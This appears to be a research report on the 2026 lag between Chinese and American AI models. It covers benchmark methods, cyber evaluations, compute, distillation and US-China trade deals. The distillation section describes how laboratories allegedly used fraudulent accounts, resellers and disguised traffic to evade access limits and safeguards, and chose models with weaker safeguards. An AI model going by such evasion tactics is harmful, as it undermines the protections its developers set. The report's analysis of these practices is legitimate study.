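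A lag measured on the day a leading Chinese model is released understates how far behind China usually is, because the lag generally grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model replaces it. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in July. If no other Chinese model had passed it, the lag would have been 194 days on the day before K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

New American releases can also widen the gap quickly. On 23 October, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the separate Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ahead of OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2. By 4 December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

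### How CAISI measures capability

CAISI's method comes from school testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, then estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converts abilities to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, so a model rated 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving the same task.

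On this scale, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means that its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI estimated the lag by drawing a trend line through each country's leading models. The American line was about eight months ahead. V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

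CAISI evaluated the next leading Chinese model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published shortly after the middle of 2026. CAISI found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released on 11 December 2025, 187 days before GLM-5.2.

The eight-month and six-month figures come from different sets of tests, so the change does not show that China gained two months in the spring. The V4 Pro evaluation included abstract reasoning puzzles, on which V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 do not include such puzzles. The two Chinese models mostly scored within two or three percentage points of each other on the tests they both took.

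CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, so its results deserve some scrutiny. But it chose its tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results, gave every model comparable software and budgets, and reproduced some of the developers' scores to check that it was running the Chinese models properly.

### Why the lags differ

Estimates of the lag differ most for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It matched American models about two months old on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but was eight months behind on CAISI's tests.

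Developers can make a model look better by reporting its best results, or by training it on tasks that closely resemble a public test. Test questions can also get into the training data by accident. Private tests largely avoid these problems. On the public SWE-bench Verified, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

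The same pattern appears across more models. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of about 110 results from 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

However, tuning to benchmarks does not explain the whole difference. V4 Pro also did badly on CAISI's 285 hacking challenges, which are public, scoring an estimated 32% to GPT-5.5's 71%. Chinese models seem to be weaker on long, multi-step tasks, which general indexes may weight less heavily than CAISI does.

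Easy tests also hide differences between models, because nearly every model gets nearly every question right. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, while four American and Chinese models scored between 97.1% and 100%. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* deals with this by dividing the history of language models into eras and choosing benchmarks that were demanding in each. The newsletter Interconnects argues that open models are always catching up because the best closed models keep making new kinds of work possible.

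How large the lag looks also depends on whether it is measured in months or in ECI points. When American models are advancing unusually fast, a Chinese model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. Epoch AI's four-month average lag for 2026 corresponds to a gap of 8 ECI points, about the same as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months.

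#### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the specialist field with the most evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 similar to closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was then four months old, at the low end of the four-to-seven-month range.

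Later in the year, Epoch AI estimated a slightly longer lag using a separate version of its index, based on cybersecurity tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on this version, and Epoch AI's summary page, *Open-weight models*, says that closed models had reached GLM-5.3's level six to seven months earlier. Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai announced the model in August but held back the weights for safety work. This delay may account for some of the measured lag.

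Kimi K3 did much worse on cybersecurity tests than on general ones. The British and American governments tested it a week after its announcement, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). It scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

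In one of the tests, models try to build attacks using 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside Google's Chrome browser. The most serious attacks let the attacker run any code they want. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that K3 never managed this, while the strongest closed models averaged 20 successes with their safeguards off. K3 had looked much stronger on Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks, where it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

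Private companies have sometimes found Chinese models more competitive than CAISI has. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. CAISI found the biggest gaps in building a working attack from a flaw the model already knew about. Both results can be right, because finding a flaw and exploiting it take different skills.

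A model that lags by six months can still be dangerous. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

#### Closed Chinese models

Raschka, UK AISI and most of Epoch AI's 2026 studies measure open-weight models rather than Chinese ones, but the best models in the two groups are largely the same. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 177 days behind the frontier, nearly twice as far behind as K3.1 Pro.

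Some Chinese companies also keep their models closed. If a closed model were better than every open one, China's true lag would be shorter than the open-weight lag, but it can't be longer. Closed models made no difference in September 2025, because Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored the same as its best open-weight model. There is less evidence for 2026, when independent testers concentrated on the open releases.

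### The gap in mid-2026

On 1 July 2026, GLM-5.2 was probably the best Chinese model available to the public. CAISI matched it with GPT-5.2, which put it 202 days behind, or about six and a half months. Artificial Analysis's scores match it with GPT-5.4 instead, which makes the gap just under four months. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models was four months.

AI 2027's claim of a six-month lag therefore held for public models. The most careful test found a lag close to that, and the general indexes show a somewhat shorter one. Copies of the AI 2027 team's August review give conflicting figures, which may be two of Epoch AI's averages, four months for open-weight models in 2026 and seven months for Chinese models since 2023.

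The gap widened in the second half of 2025, when Chinese scores stalled, and seems to have narrowed in 2026. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called the performance of Chinese open-weight models "near-frontier", although it attributed much of their progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

### Models that companies have not released

In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses its newest models for its own research before it sells them, and DeepCent's six-month lag is behind those internal models. A comparison of public models leaves out the time that each company spends testing a model or keeping it to itself. The lag between the best internal models is:

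public lag + American release delay − Chinese release delay

*AI 2027* says in a footnote that companies often take a few months to release a model after getting their first internal results. OpenAI released o3 four months after announcing it, although it changed the model in between. Chinese delays are harder to estimate. Moonshot published the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro within two weeks of announcing them, but it must have had working versions for some time before the announcements.

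If American companies take three months to release a new model and Chinese companies take one, the lag in mid-2026 would have been about 6 to 8.5 months. If both took equally long, it would have been the same as the public lag. AI 2027's figure is plausible on either assumption, but it may be too low.

CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 partly shows this hidden lead, because it included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organizations. Mythos Preview was much better than any public model in the evaluation at building software attacks, scoring 57%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. In other areas it had little or no advantage over GPT-5.5, scoring 80% to GPT-5.5's 78% on *PortBench* and 66% to GPT-5.5's 71% on the hacking challenges. Anthropic and its competitors may have had stronger models that they did not share with anyone.

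Judging by the public evidence, Chinese companies were roughly six months behind the best models on sale. Outsiders can't tell whether they were also six months behind the best models in existence, released or not, because companies rarely disclose when they first had a model of a given ability.

The difference will matter more for AI 2027's claims about 2027. In the scenario, OpenBrain does not release Agent-2 in the months after finishing it, and the public sees a growing delay between the models the company has and the ones it sells. If American companies did the same, Chinese models would appear to catch up even if they were falling further behind.

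## How Chinese laboratories stayed close with less computing power

In *Why America Wins*, a follow-up to the scenario, the AI Futures Project says DeepCent never overtakes OpenBrain mainly because it has less compute. The project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and it expected this fivefold advantage to last through 2027. The Federal Reserve's figures from October 2025 are almost the same, at 74% and 14%, according to the legal journal Just Security.

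The AI Futures Project still expected China to be only three to six months behind, partly because many companies share America's chips. Google had the most, with about 15% of the world's total, while OpenAI had 5% to 10% and DeepSeek had barely 1%. If Beijing pooled two-thirds of China's chips, its national project would have 10% of the world's total. The leading American company might have 15% to 20% by then, only 1.5 to 2 times as much.

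Better training methods also soon reach every laboratory, because researchers read each other's papers, query each other's models and change employers, and some companies and governments steal ideas. The remaining gap therefore comes mostly from differences in chips.

The Chinese government did not pool the country's chips, yet in mid-2026 the best Chinese models were only about four to six and a half months behind the best American ones. By the AI Futures Project's reasoning, Chinese companies working separately should have fallen further behind.

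### How large the lag should have been

A rough calculation shows how much further. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grows about fourfold a year, and that better algorithms cut the amount needed for a given result by about a factor of three a year. Together, these advance the frontier by a factor of 12 a year. If a company knows the same algorithms as the leader but has 1/R of its chips, then:

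lag in years = ln R / ln 12

| Comparison | Leader's advantage in chips | Expected lag |
|---|---|---|
| Leading American company and a pooled Chinese project | 1.5–2 times | 2–3 months |
| OpenAI and DeepSeek | 5–10 times | 8–11 months |
| Google and DeepSeek | 15 times | 13 months |

A pooled project would have been two or three months behind, plus the time ideas take to spread. That is close to the AI Futures Project's forecast. Without pooling, the expected lag is eight to 13 months, so other factors must have shortened it by roughly two to nine months.

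The formula is crude because it assumes that all companies use the same share of their chips for training and that Chinese companies add chips as fast as American ones. It also uses only DeepSeek's share, while the measured lag is for whichever Chinese company is ahead at the time. With half a dozen companies competing, the best one will usually be well ahead of the typical one.

### Chips bought early and rented abroad

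Chinese laboratories may have had more chips for training than these shares imply. The AI Futures Project argues that DeepSeek succeeded by buying many chips just before the controls took effect. Gregory Allen testified to Congress that Nvidia sold an enormous number of A800s and H800s to China in the year before the United States restricted them in October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China for that period, though that figure includes other products.

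The AI Futures Project expected such successes to become rarer once that opportunity closed, but Chinese companies found other chips. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), practitioners at an AI conference in Shanghai that July told Graylin that Chinese companies still trained their leading models largely on Blackwell-class chips, which they reached through partners abroad. Moonshot has allegedly used Blackwells in Southeast Asia, but Z.ai trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei's chips.

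A training run can use just a small fraction of a country's chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of a million or more H100s in mid-2026, so they could train large models abroad and use weaker chips at home to serve their customers.

### What DeepSeek's methods save

DeepSeek has published its methods in unusual detail. One of the most important is mixture of experts. A "dense" model uses all its parameters, the numbers it learns in training, to process every token (a word or part of a word). A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, which cuts the arithmetic to about an eighteenth of what a dense model of the same size would need.

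The saving is smaller when the comparison is with a dense model of the same quality, because that model could be smaller. Meta trained its dense Llama 3.1 405B for 30.8 million chip-hours on H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 for 2.8 million on H800s, which are equally fast at arithmetic, and V3 scored higher on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. Mixture of experts doesn't save memory, because all the experts have to be loaded. It also increases traffic between chips, which was the H800's weak point. DeepSeek reduced this traffic by sending each token to experts on at most four servers.

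DeepSeek also reduces the memory needed for attention, the step in which a model uses information from earlier tokens. The model stores a set of numbers for each token to avoid recomputing them, and in a long conversation these can fill a chip's memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the numbers before storing them. V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, while Llama 3.1 405B stores about 516. For a document of 128,000 tokens, this comes to 9 gigabytes instead of 66, so the same memory can serve seven users instead of one.

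DeepSeek did most of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Nvidia's Hopper chips calculate twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which also take up half the memory. Lower precision can let rounding errors build up, but in DeepSeek's trials the model's prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

Moonshot went further and designed Kimi K2 Thinking to run on 4-bit numbers, as Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026. This makes the model much cheaper to serve, although lower precision can reduce quality somewhat. American companies are working on the same techniques, but Chan argues that efficiency is more central to Chinese research because chips are scarce.

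Sparse attention reduces the computation needed to process long documents. Normally a model compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling a document's length roughly quadruples the attention computation. DeepSeek's experimental V3.2, released in September 2025, quickly scores every earlier token and runs full attention only on the 2,048 with the highest scores, or about one in 62 in a document of 128,000 tokens. The scoring also takes computation, so the total saving is smaller, but DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half when it released the model.

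These methods get much more out of China's chips, but they explain only part of the short lag. American companies can read DeepSeek's papers, and an improvement that both sides adopt doesn't change the ratio between them. The AI Futures Project also cites comparisons in which Western models from around the time of DeepSeek's R1 probably offered better performance for their price. Chinese companies may still gain somewhat more from these methods, because DeepSeek designed them around the weaknesses of the chips it could buy.

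### The cost of a training run and of a laboratory

DeepSeek's famous figure of about $6 million covers only V3's final training, which took 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each, or $5.6 million. It leaves out salaries, and DeepSeek said in the same paper that it also leaves out earlier research and trial runs. Many people took DeepSeek's low costs as proof that chips no longer mattered much. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at a further $294,000.

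The AI Futures Project wrote that the real cost was probably closer to $1.6 billion, but that figure matches a SemiAnalysis estimate of total server spending by DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it, which covers much more than V3's final training run. SemiAnalysis thought they had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, so the final run used about 4% of them for two months. At $2 per chip per hour, renting all 50,000 for a year would cost almost $900 million, and the final run would account for less than 1% of that.

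Both figures can be roughly right. A company that already knows how to train a model like V3 can do it for about $6 million, but working out the method takes a whole laboratory and a large stock of chips.

### Why catching up is cheaper than leading

American companies also use much more computing power to develop methods than to train the models they release. Epoch AI estimated that only a minority of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of models it released, with the rest going to experiments and other research.

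A laboratory that follows a leader can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. OpenAI kept o1's training method secret, but competitors learned from the preview that training a model to reason at length was worth the effort, and DeepSeek released R1 four months after that preview. A follower also needs less computing power because algorithms improve in the meantime. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed by a factor of three a year, matching a model six months later takes about 40% less.

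Published research saves Chinese companies work too. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has a design very similar to DeepSeek V3's. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that they publish weights for commercial reasons and that the government had not pressed them to stop. Chinese customers pay little for text models, so much of the companies' growth comes from abroad, where open weights attract users. But Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced models. If companies stopped publishing weights as a result, they would learn less from each other.

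Following the frontier takes fewer resources than advancing it. This is probably the largest part of the explanation, since it applies to every Chinese laboratory and to the whole period since 2023. It also helps explain why companies with plenty of chips can do worse than companies with few. Amazon has far more computing power than Moonshot, but its best open-weight model was further behind the frontier in December 2026. Computing power clearly matters, but even a difference this large didn't determine which company was ahead.

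### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do it by sending another company's model many questions and training on the answers, or by having the stronger model grade the weaker one's work. Written-out reasoning is especially useful because it shows the steps as well as the result.

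DeepSeek's R1 paper includes a good public test of distillation. DeepSeek trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by trial and error, and another on about 800,000 examples produced largely with R1. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the first copy scored 47%, the second scored 72.6%, and R1 itself scored 79.8%. Distillation brought the smaller model most of the way to R1's score with much less computing power.

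#### What American companies and agencies alleged

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek had taken its intellectual property through large-scale distillation. According to Fox News, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had disguised their traffic to get around limits on where people can use OpenAI's models.

Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The company also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

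The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are much larger. The company accuses seven Chinese laboratories and gives totals for five:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
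| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Z.ai used most of the exchanges Anthropic counted during ten days in June for cleaning up material it had already collected, rather than for producing new training examples. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. If so, tests of these models through the companies' online services may sometimes have measured Claude instead. Testing the downloaded weights avoids this problem.

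In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on distillation by six Chinese companies, which The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) lists as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the core of how these companies build models, and they objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure left out the cost of distilled data. They said only that Beijing was probably aware of the campaigns.

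#### How Chinese companies and officials replied

The three companies that Anthropic accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations, and none of the six companies in the advisory answered requests for comment.

China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, and that calling it an attack is a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, argued that Anthropic wanted to protect its monopoly.

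The ministry is right that distillation is common, but this doesn't answer the charge that companies used thousands of fake accounts to get around a ban. Anthropic and OpenAI do have an interest in the outcome, since they compete with the companies they accuse and Anthropic has long supported chip controls.

#### How much distillation could explain

Anthropic claims that the Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The public evidence doesn't establish how large that part is. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) supports sanctions over distillation but acknowledges that the record does not yet show how much any particular laboratory relies on it.

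The alleged quantities are large enough to matter in the later stages of training, when a developer teaches a model to reason, write code and use tools. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges are almost 190 times the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's experiment. They could not replace the huge amount of general text that a model learns from in the earlier stage. Even at 5,000 tokens each, they would total about 750 billion tokens, or 5% of what DeepSeek used to train V3.

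The large campaigns cannot explain why the gap was short before they began. The agencies date them from late 2024, but Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average since 2023. Some Chinese developers probably trained on American models' answers earlier, on a smaller scale.

Distillation therefore probably shortened the lag by some months in coding and agent work, and by less in other areas. In an April memo, the White House likewise said that distillers cannot reproduce an American model's full capabilities but can sell something similar for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

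### Limits on access to American models

Distillers need access to the model they want to copy. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so these laboratories mostly went through resellers with networks of fake accounts. Anthropic now asks some users it finds suspicious to verify their identity, and it shows a summary of its models' reasoning instead of the full text.

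These defenses have had some effect. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up trying to copy Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity skills and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because those models had weaker safeguards. One company's precautions may therefore only shift the copying to other models.

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government imposed a far stricter limit. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic had to turn both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, though the government's letter gave no details. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic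 Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the department's letter, which says that exports of the models no longer require a license. The same day, Anthropic announced that it would begin restoring access on 1 July, in a message that Willison (2026) reproduces.

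The order applied to foreigners everywhere, so it was not a policy on China, and it did not last long enough to have much effect on Chinese development. By the autumn, Washington had not punished companies for distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) finds that as of October the government had not put any company on its export blacklist for the practice. A bill that a House committee approved in April would require a public list of offenders and allow sanctions against them.

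Withholding a model from the public may be the most effective limit on distillation so far. In September Anthropic said it had seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, neither of which it offers to the general public.

### What Chinese developers say about their chips

Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money, though he later complained about money. In its paper on V3.2, DeepSeek attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to training with less computing power.

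At an event in January 2026, Junyang Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at no more than 20%. Lin said American companies could devote huge amounts of computing power to research, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve customers. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, suggested at the same event that the gap might be growing.

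Executives who want more chips have a reason to emphasize the shortage, but it is less obvious why they would tell investors about it. Graylin heard a calmer account in July and concludes that the shortage has become "a managed condition rather than a crisis". The laboratories still want better chips, and they use scarce engineering time to adapt their models to Chinese chips.

### Whether talent can make up for chips

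China produces about twice as many science and engineering PhDs as the United States. The AI Futures Project doubts that this gives China an advantage in AI, because American companies recruit worldwide. It also argues that even two to four times as much talent would hardly matter, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In its model of AI progress, using AI systems as good as the best human researcher to make the research workforce a thousand times larger speeds up progress only 25 times.

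By these numbers, talent could still matter a fair amount. If speed rises as a fixed power of the number of researchers, the power is ln 25 / ln 1,000, or about 0.47. Twice as many researchers would then make progress about 40% faster, and four times as many would make it 90% faster. The power could be lower, since the AI researchers in the model are better than average human ones as well as more numerous. It could also be higher for small increases, when the shortage of chips is less severe. Either way, the comparison with a thousandfold increase doesn't show that a fourfold increase would have a negligible effect.

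The argument that talent can't make up for a shortage of chips gets stronger as AI systems do more of the research. A company that can run thousands of capable AI researchers gains less from hiring another hundred people, and its chips determine how many AI researchers it can run.

### Whether the lag may still grow

AI 2027 predicts that the leader's advantage will grow in this way, but measuring the lag in months would understate the change. Suppose a Chinese company is six months behind when the American leader speeds up by 50%, and the Chinese company keeps its old pace. A year later, the capability gap has doubled, from six months of progress at the old rate to 12. But the leader passed the Chinese company's current level only eight months ago, so the lag has grown by just two months.

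Chinese companies get some of the speedup as long as they can use American models. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude to build training environments and study new model designs, and that SenseTime used it to write software and run training. This help would end if American companies kept their strongest models for themselves or got much better at identifying users. Either change would also hinder distillation, unless Chinese spies stole the weights, as they do in the AI 2027 scenario.

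The supply of chips could also get worse, because the American rule of November 2026 threatens Chinese laboratories' access to the rented Blackwells they use for their most demanding training. Huawei's Atlas 950 may replace some of that capacity. Triolo expects Moonshot and Alibaba to try it first for running and fine-tuning models, and to move their main training runs to it only if it proves reliable or they can no longer depend on Nvidia chips.

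Graylin thinks tightening export controls further would achieve less than the earlier controls did, because Chinese laboratories have already adapted to the shortage and the methods they developed will last. The AI Futures Project agrees that China's position will improve with time if AI research does not speed up dramatically before the 2030s. It expected that if enforcement stayed as weak as it was in 2025, a slight American lead in 2027 would shrink to almost nothing by 2030.

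## Trade bargaining, rare earths and Taiwan

In *AI 2027*, the US and Chinese governments gradually come to treat AI as an arms race. By August 2027, the US is tightening its chip controls, and hawks in the Chinese Communist Party want action against Taiwan to neutralize the West's advantage in chips. Chinese diplomats are trying without success to interest the US in an arms control treaty.

The real dispute of 2025 and 2026 was mainly about trade. The United States and China bargained over chips, tariffs, soybeans and magnets together, and each suspended some of its restrictions to get the other to do the same. China's strongest leverage was its control over rare earths, which play no part in the scenario. Beijing restricted exports of seven of them on 4 April 2025, the day after *AI 2027* came out, in response to Trump's new tariffs.

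### How rare-earth licensing works

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals whose most important use is in magnets. Adding a little dysprosium or terbium lets a magnet keep its strength in the heat of an electric motor. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) lists electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles among the products that need such magnets.

Other countries have rare earth deposits, but the metals are so chemically similar that they are difficult to separate, and China does most of the separation. S&P Global (2026), citing the International Energy Agency, puts China's 2024 share of key rare earths at 61% for mining and 91% for refining.

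China's April 2025 export controls cover dysprosium, terbium and five other elements, along with magnets that contain them. An exporter has to apply to the Commerce Ministry for a license and identify the buyer and the final use. The ministry normally has up to 45 working days to decide. Because exports are licensed rather than banned, officials can speed up or slow down approvals depending on how negotiations are going. Officials also learn from the applications which foreign companies depend on Chinese supplies.

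China's rare earth restrictions hurt manufacturers quickly. Its magnet exports in May 2025 were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford shut a Chicago car plant for a week because it had run short of magnets. American chip controls work much more slowly, since Chinese companies can go on using their existing chips for years. A car factory without magnets stops within weeks, and new refineries outside China take years to build. This difference gave Beijing an advantage in any short confrontation, even though the chip controls may do more damage in the long run.

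### The link to chip policy in 2025

American officials expected China's rare-earth exports to recover after the two countries cut tariffs in May 2025. When the exports stayed low, the United States blocked sales of chip-design software to China. Negotiators met in London in June. China agreed to approve more rare-earth export licenses, and the United States let the software sales resume in early July.

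About two weeks later the administration reversed its ban on the H20, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told reporters that the chip was part of the deal over magnets. This is the clearest evidence that rare earths influenced American policy on AI chips. Nvidia's lobbying for the reversal was another influence.

The next round began on 29 September 2025, when BIS issued the Affiliates Rule. Until then, a company on BIS's export control list could often avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary that BIS had not named. The new rule automatically applied the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organizations, counting their stakes together. For example, a business would be restricted if one listed company owned 30% of it and another owned 25%.

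Exporters already needed a license to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, so the rule had less effect on AI chips than on ordinary parts and equipment, including supplies for Chinese chip factories. The rule also applied to Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, because its Chinese owner was on the list.

On 9 October China announced much broader controls, which added five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium) and, for the first time, covered goods made in other countries. A foreign manufacturer would need a Chinese license if controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of a product's value.

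Part of the October package targeted the chip industry. Chinese officials would consider case by case any license application involving the most advanced processors and memory, the equipment for making them, or AI research with possible military uses. The United States had long used similar rules to stop foreign companies from selling China products made with American technology. Full enforcement would have let Beijing delay, or at least threaten to delay, the production of American AI chips in Taiwan.

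### The truce of autumn 2025

Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff and then met Xi in South Korea on 30 October. China agreed to pause the October controls for a year. Beijing said the United States would roll back its widened restrictions on Chinese companies in return, according to Bloomberg's *Trump and Xi Ease Tension With Truce on Tariffs, Rare Earths* (2025). The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and halved its fentanyl-related tariffs.

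The American account of the deal overstated what China had conceded. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) said China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed rare-earth controls. China kept the April licensing system but, as Fortune (2025) reported, agreed to issue general licenses for American customers and their suppliers. A general license covers repeated shipments, so buyers don't have to wait for approval each time, but the ministry can still withhold or withdraw it.

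The German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* describes the result as a return to the situation before September 2025. Both governments mostly withdrew measures they had just introduced, but the exchange was uneven. China kept its most effective older measure and had shown that it could get a new American technology control suspended within six weeks.

The truce also seems to have discouraged further American controls, including new additions of Chinese companies to the export control list.

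| Measure | Introduced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's licenses for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| China's ban on sales of dual-use goods to 16 American organizations | April 2025 | Suspended for two months from 10 November, but exporters need licenses |
| China's wider rare-earth controls | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users and uses |
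| The American Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

### The meetings of 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a Board of Trade for non-sensitive goods and a Board of Investment, and China promised to buy American farm products and Boeing aircraft. China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* notes that the Supreme Court had already struck down a core part of Trump's tariffs. Trump therefore had less to threaten China with than in 2025, while Beijing's rare-earth licensing was still in place.

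The two sides again gave different accounts of what they had agreed. According to The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026), the White House said China would address shortages of some specialty rare earths, but the Chinese Commerce Ministry's summary did not mention the subject. NPR's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) compared the two governments' statements and found that neither announced an extension of the truce.

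Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The leaders endorsed mutual tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and extended the truce by two months. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the White House also said it was still working with China to return rare-earth shipments to "appropriate levels". This was nearly a year after the controls had supposedly been eliminated.

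The one-year suspensions were due to expire in the second week of November. BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). On 9 November China extended the suspension of its October 2025 rare-earth controls until January while negotiations on a longer-lasting deal continued, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organizations it had listed in April 2025, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

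The short extension probably suited both governments. They could keep negotiating without giving up the threat to restore their restrictions in January.

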